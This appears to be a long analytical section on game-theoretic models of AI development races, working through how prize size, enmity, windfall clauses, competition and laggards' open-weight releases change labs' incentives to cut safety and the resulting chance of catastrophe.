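In Gan's model the response can go either way. When one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win. A rival with better odds has more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason for care. But if its odds were low to begin with, extra speed now improves them by more than before. With two labs the first effect always dominates, because a contender near an even chance gains almost nothing extra from speed when its odds improve. With N labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if

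Π/B > N(N − 2).

The prize must exceed three times B with three labs and eight times B with four. In a crowded race with a moderate prize, a lab that holds back slightly may therefore prompt the others to speed up.

Gan's three labs are exactly on the dividing line, so if one slows down slightly, the other two don't respond. But if one cuts its research share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the three labs would achieve by slowing down together.

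## What counts as the prize

In Gan's model, labs compete for a prize Π, and each also keeps a value B as long as no lab causes a disaster. A lab will wait another month only if waiting cuts cumulative hazard by at least a minimum amount, called the hurdle. With three labs, competition for the prize contributes 7.5 percent a month to the hurdle. Halving Π lowers that contribution to 5 percent, halving B raises it to 10 percent, and halving both leaves it unchanged. All three changes make winning less valuable, because the winner receives Π + B, but only halving Π alone makes the labs more patient.

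### Prize level and prize spread

The 2013 model behaves similarly because enmity is a ratio. Let W be a developer's payoff from winning safely, L its payoff when a rival wins safely, and D its payoff after a disaster. (W stood for the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model, but here it is the whole payoff.) Then

e = (W − L)/(W − D).

W is the prize level and W − L is the prize spread. The table shows how different changes in the payoffs affect enmity. It also shows the leader's safety level when capabilities are public and the gap is 0.15. Both developers have the same payoffs in the table because the runner-up's enmity sets the leader's safety level in this case.

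| Change | W | L | D | Spread | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| W and L halve | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| W and L both fall by 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| W falls by 2, L rises by 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| None, but a disaster costs 10 | 10 | 4 | −10 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| W and L halve, and a disaster costs 10 | 5 | 2 | −10 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

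If W and L both halve while D is zero, a developer has half as much to gain from beating its rival and half as much to lose in a disaster, so the changes cancel out. Scaling all profits equally also doesn't affect the choices of firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because they weigh the proportional gain in profit against the hazard.

Both payoffs might fall by 2 if a free product took the same amount of business from every developer. Winning would still be worth 6 more than losing, but a winner would lose only 8 in a disaster instead of 10. The smaller prize therefore makes the leader less careful, because it gains as much from rushing as before and has less to lose.

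The leader takes more care when the winner's payoff, W, falls to 8 and the loser's payoff, L, rises to 5, which could happen if the loser can use some of the winner's technology. In general, a fall in W lowers enmity, e, only if L falls by less than (1 − e) times the fall in W. If enmity starts at 0.6, for example, a drop of 2 in W makes the race safer only if L drops by less than 0.8.

Halving W and L does lower enmity if a disaster does harm beyond the loss of the prize. A disaster payoff of −10, for example, might represent lawsuits or danger to the developers' own lives. The spread, which gives a developer reason to hurry, then halves from 6 to 3. The difference between a safe win and a disaster, which gives it reason to be careful, shrinks only from 20 to 15, because the disaster payoff stays at −10.

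A narrower spread therefore lowers risk as long as the loss from a disaster does not shrink just as fast, whereas a lower prize level can raise or lower risk. Roussel and colleagues vary only the spread. They fix the value of a safe win at 1, so shrinking the winner's advantage raises the loser's payoff. Lowering the prize level would instead raise C, the harm from losing control, because they measure C relative to a safe win. In the last two rows of the table, C rises from 1 to 2.

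### Giving part of the prize away

A *windfall clause* is a promise by developers to donate a large share of any extremely high profits from AI to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for reasons of fairness. Bova and colleagues add it to the 2013 model and find that it can also make the race safer.

In their version, the winner gives away a share τ of its prize. The firms care about the good causes to some extent, and the *donation enmity* d measures how far a donation falls short of keeping the money. Every firm, including the losers, gets a value of 1 − d from each unit that the winner donates. The clause changes enmity from e to

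e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose enmity is 0.5, the capability gap is 0.2 and capabilities are public. Without a clause, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If the firms pledge half the prize, with a donation enmity of 0.4, a safe winner keeps 0.5 and gets 0.3 from the donation, for a total of 0.8. A loser gets 0.25 from the half its rival keeps and the same 0.3 from the donation, for a total of 0.55. The difference between the two payoffs is now 0.25, so enmity falls to 0.25/0.8, or 0.31, and the leader raises its safety level to 0.64. Its expected payoff also rises, from 0.40 to 0.51, because the extra safety is worth more to it than the share of the prize it gives away.

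If d is 1, the firms place no value on the good causes, so donating half the prize is the same to them as destroying it. A safe winner then gets 0.5 and a loser 0.25, enmity remains at 0.5, and the leader is no more careful than before. In this model, the clause improves safety because the loser shares in the value of the donation, so the loser's payoff either rises or falls by less than the winner's.

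Firms may even want to join, because pledging the whole prize reduces enmity to zero, so the winner takes full precautions and every firm receives 1 − d for certain. For two firms with e at 0.5 and μ at 2, the expected payoff without a clause is 0.58, so both gain from a full pledge if d is below 0.42. With μ at 1, the race is more dangerous, that payoff falls to 0.44, and the limit on d rises to 0.56. Near that limit, a firm would rather see its rival win than give its own winnings away, but it still gains by joining because racing without the clause is so risky.

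These figures apply before any firm knows who will be ahead. A firm that already knows it is the leader can accept a smaller pledge. In the example with a gap of 0.2, pledging 71 percent of the prize is enough to bring the leader to complete safety, and it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.71. If the lead was already wide enough for complete safety, signing would only reduce the leader's payoff.

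The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no firm could stay out and benefit from the others' promises. It is less clear who would enforce it, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner with enough power might disrupt the legal proceedings against it. Their result also depends on how strongly the leader's safety responds to enmity in the 2013 model, where the firm with the higher score is certain to win.

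### When the winner takes everything

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan studies a different choice, that of when to deploy a system that is nearly ready. Two players can each deploy AGI. The first to do so, the leader, pays a cost I. The AGI is safe with probability s and then creates a value V, of which the follower receives a share f. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a harm H. Their expected payoffs are

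leader: (1 − f)sV − (1 − s)H − I

follower: fsV − (1 − s)H.

The expected harm again cancels out, so leading is better when (1 − 2f)sV is greater than I, or

V > I/[(1 − 2f)s].

Suppose the cost is 10, the probability of safety is 0.8 and the harm is 100, all invented numbers. If the follower gets nothing, each player wants to deploy first once AGI is worth more than 12.5. At a value of 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so both would rather lead. Deployment is profitable in expectation only above a value of 37.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region" because players deploy there even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had.

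A larger share for the follower raises the value at which players deploy, from 25 if the follower gets a quarter to 62.5 if it gets 40 percent. At 62.5, deployment is also just worthwhile for the two players together, whose combined harm is 200. The share needed to make the individual and joint thresholds match rises with the harm but never exceeds half. At half, leading brings no advantage, and neither player would deploy first however safe the AGI was, since each would prefer the other to bear the cost. Tan accepts erring towards delay because it only postpones the benefits of AGI, while a catastrophe could be permanent.

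The prize level matters in this model too. If V falls from 20 to 10 while the cost of deployment stays at 10, V drops below the threshold of 12.5 and neither player deploys. If the cost also halved, the threshold would fall to 6.25 and both would still race.

Some of the reward for going first may have nothing to do with profit. Suppose a player thinks that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. If unsafe AGI causes a harm of 100, deploying first reduces the expected harm by 10, which is enough to cover the cost. The player would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value to it. Tan calls this extra motive the *saviour premium*, and it grows with the harm that the player fears. A developer that races for this reason would not slow down if its market became less profitable.

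Tan also considers a liability that falls on the leader alone if it deploys an unsafe AGI, which narrows the gap between leading and following by making leading worse. When the winner takes everything, the liability would have to be twice the harm each player suffers for deployment to match the two players' joint interest. Tan accepts that no developer could put up that much money against a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller sum could still cause some delay.

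### Escaping competition

The prize spread is the difference between the payoff from winning and the payoff from losing to a rival. A leader also compares advancing with standing still, and lower profits can make standing still much less attractive.

Suppose a leader earns 10 if it keeps its current model and 14 if it builds a better one. A rival then releases an equivalent of the current model for free. The leader now earns 2 if it keeps its current model and 10 if it builds the better one. Its profits are lower in both cases, but the gain from advancing has doubled from 4 to 8. This result depends on how long the better model stays ahead. If rivals soon match that model too, the leader might earn only 4 from building it, for a gain of 2.

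The next table gives the highest chance of disaster that the leader would accept in order to advance, both when a disaster only wipes out the leader's profit and when it also costs the leader 20.

| Situation | Profit if it stands still | Profit if it advances | Gain | Accepted risk, profit only | Accepted risk, with a further loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 10 | 14 | 4 | 29% | 12% |
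| After it, with a lasting advantage for the better model | 2 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| After it, if rivals soon match the better model | 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 8% |

When only profit is at stake, the leader accepts more risk after the release, even if the gain from advancing has shrunk, because it has little left to lose. When the further loss of 20 is also at stake, the smaller gain makes the leader more careful.

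*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) builds a general model on this comparison between profit after an advance and profit without one. Two firms sell the same product, and each does research to lower its costs. They are always either level or one step apart. A firm one step ahead takes the whole market, and the other earns nothing. Level firms share some of the profit a leader would make, and they keep less of it when competition is stronger.

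If a leader earns 10 and level firms earn 5 each, a level firm gains 5 by moving ahead. If competition reduces level firms' earnings to zero, it gains 10. Aghion and colleagues call this stronger incentive to move ahead the *escape-competition effect*. Competition also leads a laggard to do less research, because catching up now earns it nothing instead of 5, though it is still a step towards taking the lead.

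The total effect depends on the share of time the firms are level. The results below apply the paper's formulas to a case where each advance doubles a firm's productivity and the laggard, even without research, catches up by copying at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time.

| Share of a leader's profit that each level firm keeps | Research rate of a level firm | Research rate of a laggard | Time the firms spend level | Innovations per unit of time |
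|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 39% | 0.785 |
| 35% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 33% | 0.793 |
| 0% | 0.78 | 0.26 | 25% | 0.772 |

Innovation first rises and then falls as competition gets stronger, a pattern economists call an *inverted U*. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to pull ahead, so they stay level for longer and stronger competition can spur more innovation. When competition is strong, one firm soon pulls ahead and the discouraged laggard is slow to catch up. Aghion and colleagues show that innovation can also rise or fall across the whole range of competition, depending on the size of each advance and how easy it is to copy.

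"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" (Aghion et al., 2005) found that innovation first rose and then fell as competition increased, using data on 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5 percent. The pattern held when the paper used privatisations, competition rulings and the European single market to isolate changes in competition that innovation was unlikely to have caused. The inverted U was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close.

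A laboratory experiment supports the two opposing effects. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) paired people as competing firms and varied how much profit the firms could keep when they were level with each other. Letting them keep less made competition stronger, which led level players to invest more in research and laggards to invest less. Laggards cut back most when the game was likely to end soon, since they then had little time to overtake after catching up.

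The evidence is less consistent on what happens when technology spreads. According to *An empirical model of fleet modernization* (2024), a Dutch study by Polder and Veldhuizen also found an inverted U, but concluded that the spread of technology within an industry made competition's effect on innovation negative. This is hard to reconcile with the British finding that competition has a stronger effect on firms that are close together.

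A second motive, protecting existing profits, gives a monopolist with high rents a reason to hurry. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, contrast two older arguments. Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer would, because the innovation partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Gilbert and Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist also has more to lose if the newcomer innovates first. If a monopolist earns 10 and two competitors would earn 3 each, the newcomer gains 3 by entering and the monopolist saves 7 by keeping it out. If cheap alternatives had already reduced the monopolist's profit to 5, it would save only 2.

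Competition strengthens the motive to escape low profits but weakens the motive to protect high ones. Which effect is stronger for the leading AI developer depends on whether it would lose its profits if it stopped improving, or only if a particular rival overtook it.

None of these studies measured safety. A firm that wants to advance faster can hire more researchers or buy more chips without skipping any precautions. The results show when firms have more reason to advance, which gives them a reason to cut safety only if safety slows them down.

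Aghion and colleagues' 2005 model is also of little use for studying a firm that is already well ahead. The laggard automatically copies the leader's previous technology when the leader advances, so the lead never exceeds one step and the leader does no research. The escape effect applies to an AI leader only once its rivals have nearly caught up.

### Today's profits and the final prize

An AI developer earns rents from the models it sells now, and it may receive a much larger prize for being first to build *transformative AI*, which would irreversibly change most aspects of society. A price war clearly threatens the rents. Whether it also reduces the prize is disputed, and the results of formal race models depend heavily on the answer.

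Profits that a developer has already earned and will keep whatever happens should not affect its choice about safety. Adding 2 to W, L and D in the 2013 model doesn't change the differences between them, so enmity stays the same. Today's rents matter to the extent that future rents depend on who wins and on avoiding a disaster. Even then, these rents may be small compared with the final prize. If winning is worth 20 in ordinary rents and 200 in the final prize, halving the rents reduces the total by less than 5 percent.

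Tan's position implies that cheap models would barely reduce the final prize. He argues that AGI would give the first country to build it decisive military, political and economic dominance, whereas the winner of an ordinary patent race gains only market share. The leader loses customers to a free copy of last year's model, but the copy gives nobody a share of that dominance. In Tan's formula, V and f describe the AGI itself, so current prices do not affect the decision to deploy it.

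Even the effect on today's rents may be smaller than falling prices suggest. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that, after accounting for speed and token use, Kimi K3 offered customers another credible supplier but no clear cost advantage. Switching is also costly, and many customers still pay several times the price of open models. Use of both open and closed models grew after the release of DeepSeek-R1.

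The opposing view is that open models would reduce the final prize if they stayed close to the frontier until the end, because others could soon offer much the same thing as the first developer to build transformative AI. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* does not rule out a future open model that overtakes the closed ones and is still cheaper. In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid dependence on one supplier, according to the current version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025). If that also held for transformative AI, the follower's share in Tan's model would be well above zero.

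Some researchers also doubt that winning would be so decisive. Roussel and colleagues cite a challenge by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and therefore let the winner's advantage range from none to total.

Much of this disagreement is about time. The open models in Raschka's comparison trailed the closed frontier by two to six months. An open equivalent released after four months would remove much of the prize if the first developer needed a year to turn transformative AI into a lasting advantage, but it would come too late if that developer needed only a week. A laggard that built an equivalent might also never release it, either by choice or because its government forbade publication.

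Early customers could also help a leader keep its advantage. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* describes a *data flywheel*, in which companies that build products on a model learn from their users how to adapt and test it. Some of what they learn applies only to that family of models, which gives them a reason to stay with the same supplier. Customers lost to open models today might be hard to win back, so a price war could reduce a developer's commercial gains from transformative AI even if it had no effect on the military or political gains.

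For now, the effect on rents is easier to support than the effect on the final prize. A developer can observe lower prices today, but it will expect a smaller final prize only if it believes that open releases will continue at the frontier and arrive before the winner's lead becomes permanent. Otherwise, it would treat cheap open models mostly as a loss of income.

### Rents as a budget

A loss of income can still change the race, because rents fund research as well as reward it. Griffith and Van Reenen trace this point to Schumpeter, who argued in 1943 that competition leaves firms with less money to invest. They add that the argument holds only if financial markets are imperfect, since otherwise a firm with a profitable idea could borrow the money or sell shares.

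Investors may be more willing to replace lost income for capability research than for safety research, because capability research can earn them a share of the prize, while much of the benefit of safety research goes to rivals and the public. Suppose a developer spends 90 on capability research and 10 on safety, all from its rents, and the rents then fall to 70. If investors supply 30 for capability research alone, the developer can still spend 10 of its own money on safety. The safety budget is at risk if the rents fall below 10, or if the investors gain a say in how the developer spends its own money.

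If nobody replaces the lost income, the developer must cut its total spending to 70. It could keep the same proportions, with 63 for capability research and 7 for safety. Development would then take longer, leaving more time for safety research, but less of that research would happen each month. In Bueno de Mesquita et al.'s model, smaller budgets raise the chance of disaster when there are few firms and lower it when there are many.

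Lower prices also reduce the income a developer gives up by using its chips for research. Suppose a group of chips earns 5 a day from customers and the developer values their use in capability research at 4, so it rents them to customers. If competition reduces the income to 3, the developer does better by moving the chips to research, though it is poorer than before. This could speed up development for as long as the developer can pay its bills.

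*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that demand for computing power did not fall after R1 came out. But total demand includes the computing power used to serve customers, so it can't show how developers' spending on capability research or safety changed.

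## Whether a laggard's open release raises or lowers risk

When a laggard publishes its weights, it changes who can compete with the leader and how much winning is worth, but it doesn't improve its own model. Suppose the leader's model scores 58, the laggard's scores 55, and two other developers' models score 48 and 45. Immediately after the release, the other two can run the model that scores 55, so the leader has three rivals within 3 points instead of one. The capability gap Δ, the distance between the leader and its closest rival, is still 3. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, the leader would keep the same safety level, because only its gap to the runner-up matters.

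The gap may narrow later, since three developers can now try to improve on 55. If each has an independent one-in-four chance of catching the leader within six months, the chance that at least one does rises from 25 to 58 percent. But the leader can also study the release, and if it publishes nothing itself, it may learn more from the laggard than the laggard learns from it, which could widen the gap.

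Recipients also need the hardware to run what they download. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running Kimi K3. That requirement excludes a small hospital, but it probably excludes few of the developers capable of competing with the leader.

A release also adds only what a recipient would otherwise have lacked. Commey calculates this for attackers and defenders by multiplying a model's usefulness by the chance that a group would not have found a substitute by a given date. The same reasoning applies to rival developers. If a developer had an 80 percent chance of matching the laggard on its own within a year, its gain from the release, measured at the end of that year, is a fifth of the gain for a developer that had no chance of doing so.

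An open release can reduce the leader's rents sooner, because customers can switch to a cheap substitute before any rival has trained a better model. Commey lists what a developer protects by keeping its weights private: subscription revenue, users' dependence on its product, usage data, and control over the products others build on it. A laggard may release a model partly to turn the leader's product into an interchangeable good. It may do this even when the release is bad for society, because others bear most of the harm from misuse.

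The risk in a race model comes only from the developers, so the calculations below leave out misuse by people who download the weights. Commey includes this misuse, along with the benefit to defenders who could not otherwise get a comparable model. He compares four policies, ranging from controlled access to releasing the weights with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

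### Bostrom's argument about openness

In 2017, when leading developers still published much of their research, Bostrom examined how more openness would affect a race in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He uses "openness" to mean releasing all source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely, which goes well beyond publishing the weights of a finished model. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so he expects more of them to be near the front in the final stages of the race.

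He thinks this would take two options away from the leader. The first is to pause. Suppose making a system safe takes six months of work that can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. A leader that is a year ahead can do this work and still finish first, but a leader that is two months ahead would have to give up its lead. The second is to use safety measures that make the system worse. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large advantage could run the safe one and stay ahead.

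A larger group of close rivals is also more likely to include one that goes ahead without safeguards. If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of waiting, two rivals both wait 81 percent of the time, but ten all wait only 35 percent of the time.

The six-month example has a threshold that the 2013 formula lacks. Narrowing the lead from twelve months to seven still leaves the leader able to pause, but narrowing it further to five does not. Once the lead is too short, a smaller prize might still persuade the leader to pause, depending on how careful its rival is.

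If skipping the safety work carries a 40 percent chance of disaster, a leader that skips it gets 0.6 on average under the 2013 model's payoffs. If the leader pauses and loses to a rival with only a 10 percent chance of disaster, it gets 0.9 × (1 − e), where e is enmity, so it prefers to pause when e is below one third. If the rival would also skip the work, pausing is worth 0.6 × (1 − e), which is less than 0.6 for any positive e. Narrowing the prize spread then cannot make the leader pause unless it stops caring who wins.

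But Bostrom also argues that developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed ahead of safety, and should find it easier to cooperate. In the 2013 model, this higher payoff for losers would mean lower enmity.

Losers will expect this only if the winner is committed to sharing. Bostrom considers a developer that is open early on and closes before the final stage. The developer loses little by being open early, because the information would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. But if a developer can stop publishing whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't credibly commit it to sharing advanced AI later. Moonshot can't withdraw the weights it has already published, but having published them doesn't oblige it to publish its next model.

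### When the gap narrows

The 2013 model with public capabilities has the simplest break-even point. The leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so if the gap shrinks, enmity must fall by the same proportion to keep the risk constant. For example, if the gap is 0.30 and enmity is 0.60, the risk is 50 percent. These numbers, like those in the other break-even calculations, are illustrations, not estimates.

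| Fall in enmity | Risk if the gap stays at 0.30 | Risk if the gap halves to 0.15 | Risk if the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 69% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 0% | 37.5% | 100% |

If the release halves the capability gap, a 20 percent fall in enmity undoes only a quarter of the increase in risk. A 50 percent fall cancels the increase, and a 60 percent fall leaves the race safer than before the release. If the release closes the gap completely, the race ends in disaster at any enmity above zero.

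Halving enmity takes a large change in payoffs. An enmity of 0.6 could mean that a developer gets 10 from its own safe win, 4 from a rival's safe win and 0 from a disaster. If the payoff from a rival's safe win stays at 4, the payoff from the developer's own safe win has to fall by 43 percent, to 5.7, to lower enmity to 0.3.

The runner-up's payoffs set the leader's safety level. An open release that takes customers from the leader therefore lowers risk only if the runner-up also expects to earn less from being first, for example because it expects free copies of whatever the winner builds to be available.

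### When another contender joins

A release that brings in a new contender won't narrow the gap in every race, so a better comparison averages over all the capabilities the teams might have. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for the total risk with public information become simple when μ, the range of capabilities, is 1:

two teams: e − e²/3

three teams: 3e/2 − e² + e³/4.

At an enmity of 0.5, adding a third team raises the risk from 42 to 53 percent. Enmity would have to fall by 29 percent, to about 0.354, to bring the risk back to 42 percent. If a team's own safe win was worth 10 to it and a rival's safe win was worth 5, this would mean reducing the value of its own win to 7.7 while the rival's win stayed at 5.

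The average gap between the top two teams falls by only 25 percent when a third team joins. The required cut is larger because the most dangerous races, those with very small gaps, occur one and a half times as often with three teams as with two.

A release that creates several contenders needs a larger cut in enmity to offset it. The cut is 45 percent when the race grows from two teams to four, and 55 percent when it grows from two to five. Adding a fifth team to a race of four requires a cut of only about 18 percent, so one more competitor matters most when the leader has few rivals.

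These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical recipient. The model draws the new team's capability from the same range as everyone else's, so it is as likely to lead as any other team. A developer that builds on a laggard's release and has less computing power than the leader would come first or second less often.

### When luck can decide the race

In the logistic contest, the marginal gain from speed is the prize spread multiplied by p(1 − p)/σ, where p is the leader's chance of winning and σ measures luck. When p(1 − p) rises, this gain stays constant only if the spread falls by the same factor. In the next table, σ is 4 months.

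| Change in the lead | Rise in the gain from speed | Cut in the spread that cancels it | Cut needed if the leader's haste does harm only when it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 8 months to 4 | 87% | 47% | 56% |
| From 4 months to 2 | 20% | 16% | 29% |
| From 2 months to 0 | 6% | 6% | 24% |

The third column applies if a hasty developer can cause an accident whether or not it wins. The cuts in the last column are larger because a leader whose rival has caught up is also less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts.

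Commey reports that the UK AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, down from six to ten months in 2025 tests. If a leader's advantage shrank from 8 months to 5.5, the midpoints of those ranges, the spread would have to fall by 35 percent, or by 41 percent if haste does harm only when the leader wins. But the institute measured the lag between open and closed models, not the gap between the leader and its closest rival, and one laggard's release did not cause the whole change.

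Roussel and colleagues model a similar calculation for two states that can only pause or race. The leader's willingness to pause against a racing rival depends on the winner's advantage multiplied by the leader's chance of losing. When the gap falls from 2σ to σ, the winner's advantage has to fall by 56 percent to keep the leader equally willing. The laggard becomes more willing to pause as the gap narrows. With the prize unchanged, the minimum cost of disaster (1 + C in their notation) at which it will pause alongside a pausing leader falls by 17 percent, because it is now more likely to win and so has more to lose by taking risks.

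### Why the answers differ in a close race

At a gap of zero, the 2013 model and the logistic contest seem to contradict each other. In the first, reducing enmity doesn't help unless it falls to zero. In the second, a 6 percent cut in the spread is enough to cancel the effect that the last two months of narrowing have on the gain from speed.

When luck affects who wins the race, halving the prize spread halves the gain from a small cut in safety, and a developer can reach a point where cutting further isn't worthwhile. Without luck, the smallest cut breaks a tie, so two equal developers keep cutting however small the spread is.

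We can see this by adding luck to the race with an enmity of 0.6. At parity, the marginal gain from speed, es/(4σ), equals the marginal loss, 1/2, when both developers choose a safety level of s = 2σ/e. This safety level is above zero and rises as enmity, e, falls. The table compares the results for σ = 0.1 with those without luck.

| Gap | Risk without luck | Cut in enmity that restores the risk at 0.30 | Risk with luck | Cut in enmity that restores the risk at 0.30 |
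|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50% | none | 51% | none |
| 0.15 | 75% | 50% | 62% | 23% |
| 0 | 100% | impossible | 67% | 32% |

At a capability gap of 0.30, the risk is almost the same in the versions of the model with and without luck. As the gap closes, the risk rises by 16 percentage points with luck and by 50 without it. In the version with luck, a fall in enmity of about a third is enough to offset the whole rise. Someone who believes that the first developer to cross a threshold is certain to win should therefore worry much more about a release that makes the race close than someone who believes luck also matters.

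These calculations assume that both developers' enmity falls equally, but a laggard that usually publishes may lower only the leader's. The leader can use the result if the laggard wins and publishes it, but the laggard still has as much to lose as before because the leader would keep its own result private. When the model includes luck and the gap is 0.15, halving only the leader's enmity lowers the risk from 62 to 56 percent, while halving both developers' enmity lowers it to 24 percent. Without luck, halving only the leader's enmity doesn't change the risk.

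### A fourth lab in Gan's model

In Gan's model, a fourth lab raises the hurdle for another month's delay from 8.3 to 10.6 percent. To bring the hurdle back to 8.3 percent, the prize Π has to fall by about 37 percent, from 3 times B (the value each lab keeps if there is no catastrophe) to 1.9 times B. If the release brings in two new labs instead of one, the prize has to fall by 49 percent.

The effect on risk depends on whether the release reduces B or the prize. If B halves and the prize stays the same, the hurdle for three labs rises from 8.3 to about 10.8 percent, slightly more than it would rise if a fourth lab joined. If a fourth lab joins and B also halves, the prize has to fall by 68 percent to offset both changes.

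Gan's sensitivity tests show how this could affect the chance of catastrophe. With his baseline inputs, the chance is 75 percent for three racing labs. If the prize falls by two thirds, it drops to 49 percent. If B falls by two thirds instead, the labs put every available chip into capability research, and the chance rises to 81 percent.

A price war could plausibly reduce B before it reduces the prize for leading the industry. Open copies of existing models take ordinary business from every lab, including those that won't end up leading, while the prize may depend on much stronger systems that nobody has built yet. A laggard's release could therefore make the labs race harder even before it adds any contenders.

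The 37 percent figure assumes that a fourth lab does not add to the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each lab adds its own danger, the prize doesn't have to fall at all to keep the other labs as patient as before. But the prize would still have to fall by roughly 30 percent to keep the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent, based on interpolation between Gan's results.

It is unclear which assumption fits labs that build on the same published weights. Bostrom points out that systems made from the same template may all contain the same flaw. If three independent systems each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 27 percent. If they all depend on one shared component with a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of a failure drops to 10 percent, but a failure would affect all three systems and leave none to help contain the damage.

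### If every lab published everything

In the cases so far, a laggard releases one model while the leader keeps its work private. Gan also considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes each capability finding immediately. All the labs then share one frontier and reach the end of the period at the same time. In this case, openness makes the race far safer.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
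|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing in private | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Private research, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Every lab publishes every finding at once | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Publication removes one reason for haste. A lab can no longer get ahead, because its rivals have each finding as soon as it does, so each of the three labs wins the prize a third of the time regardless of how hard it works. This effect alone would bring the chance of catastrophe down to 12 percent.

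The second reason is that a lab working in private bears all of the delay from its own restraint but prevents only its share of the danger. On a shared frontier, restraint that would have delayed one lab by a month delays all three by about a third of a month, and it reduces the industry's hazard by as much as before. Each lab therefore weighs the danger against the delay as the three would if they decided together, so they slow to the pace that Gan calculates for a common rule.

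Bostrom expects openness to make a race more dangerous, while Gan finds that it can remove the race. They differ over whether a developer can gain a private advantage. Bostrom imagines developers that share most of their knowledge but can still win by adding one last insight or skipping the safety work at the end. In Gan's ideal case, no developer can do either, because every insight becomes public immediately and the share of computing power for safety research is fixed.

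The second assumption is more questionable, because even if every finding were public, a lab could still deploy the shared system a month before its rivals by skipping a month of tests. Partial openness might therefore be more dangerous than either secrecy or complete openness, since it narrows the gap between developers while leaving each a way to get ahead.

### Why a laggard's release falls short of this

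Gan gives three reasons why real releases don't achieve the ideal. The first is that they come with a lag. A lab that publishes its findings after two months can be at most two months ahead of rivals that have all its earlier work. In Gan's contest, a two-month lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises the lab's chance of winning from 33 to 37 percent. With a six-month lag, its chance can reach 44 percent.

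A short lag therefore limits how much a lab can gain by hurrying. Up to that limit, each month of head start still improves its odds against each rival by about 8 percent, so it has as much reason as before to gain the first month. Commey notes that Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model. But rivals could not use the underlying research while Moonshot was still training the model, so the relevant lag is likely much longer than eleven days.

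Second, labs keep some of their research private. A laggard that publishes a model every few months can still compete using everything it has learned since its last release.

Gan's third reason is that published findings reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out. If all the labs in one country published everything, they might stop racing each other but could still race a foreign lab that published nothing.

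A laggard's open release puts the leader in much the same position as a lab that keeps its work private while its rivals publish. Suppose three labs each make one useful discovery a month. If all of them publish, each has 36 discoveries after a year. If one keeps its discoveries secret but uses everyone else's, it still has 36, while the other two have only 24 each. The secretive lab is ahead because the others are open, and it still has every reason to hurry.

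An open release may slow the laggard, because working faster does little to close the gap if the leader can quickly copy the laggard's findings. This effect is weaker for a laggard that publishes only finished weights, since it can use its latest research for months before anyone else sees it.

### When each effect is larger

The leader's position before the release matters most in a race with luck. Suppose again that σ is 4 months. If a release cuts the leader's lead from 12 months to 4, the prize spread has to fall by 77 percent to keep the leader's gain from speed constant. If the release cuts the lead from 2 months to 1, the spread has to fall by 5 percent, or by 14 percent if haste does harm only when the leader wins. A release is therefore more likely to make the leader careful when the race was already close. Without luck the opposite holds, because the last part of the lead to disappear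 is the hardest to offset.

A release also has to reduce the part of the prize that developers are racing for. If ordinary rents are worth 20 to the winner and the final prize 200, as in the earlier example, and a loser gets nothing, halving the rents lowers the spread by about 4.5 percent. In the same contest, this is enough to offset the narrowing of a lead from 2 months to 1, but if the leader was 8 months ahead, it offsets the loss of only about a week. To offset a larger change, the release would also have to lower the final prize that developers expect.

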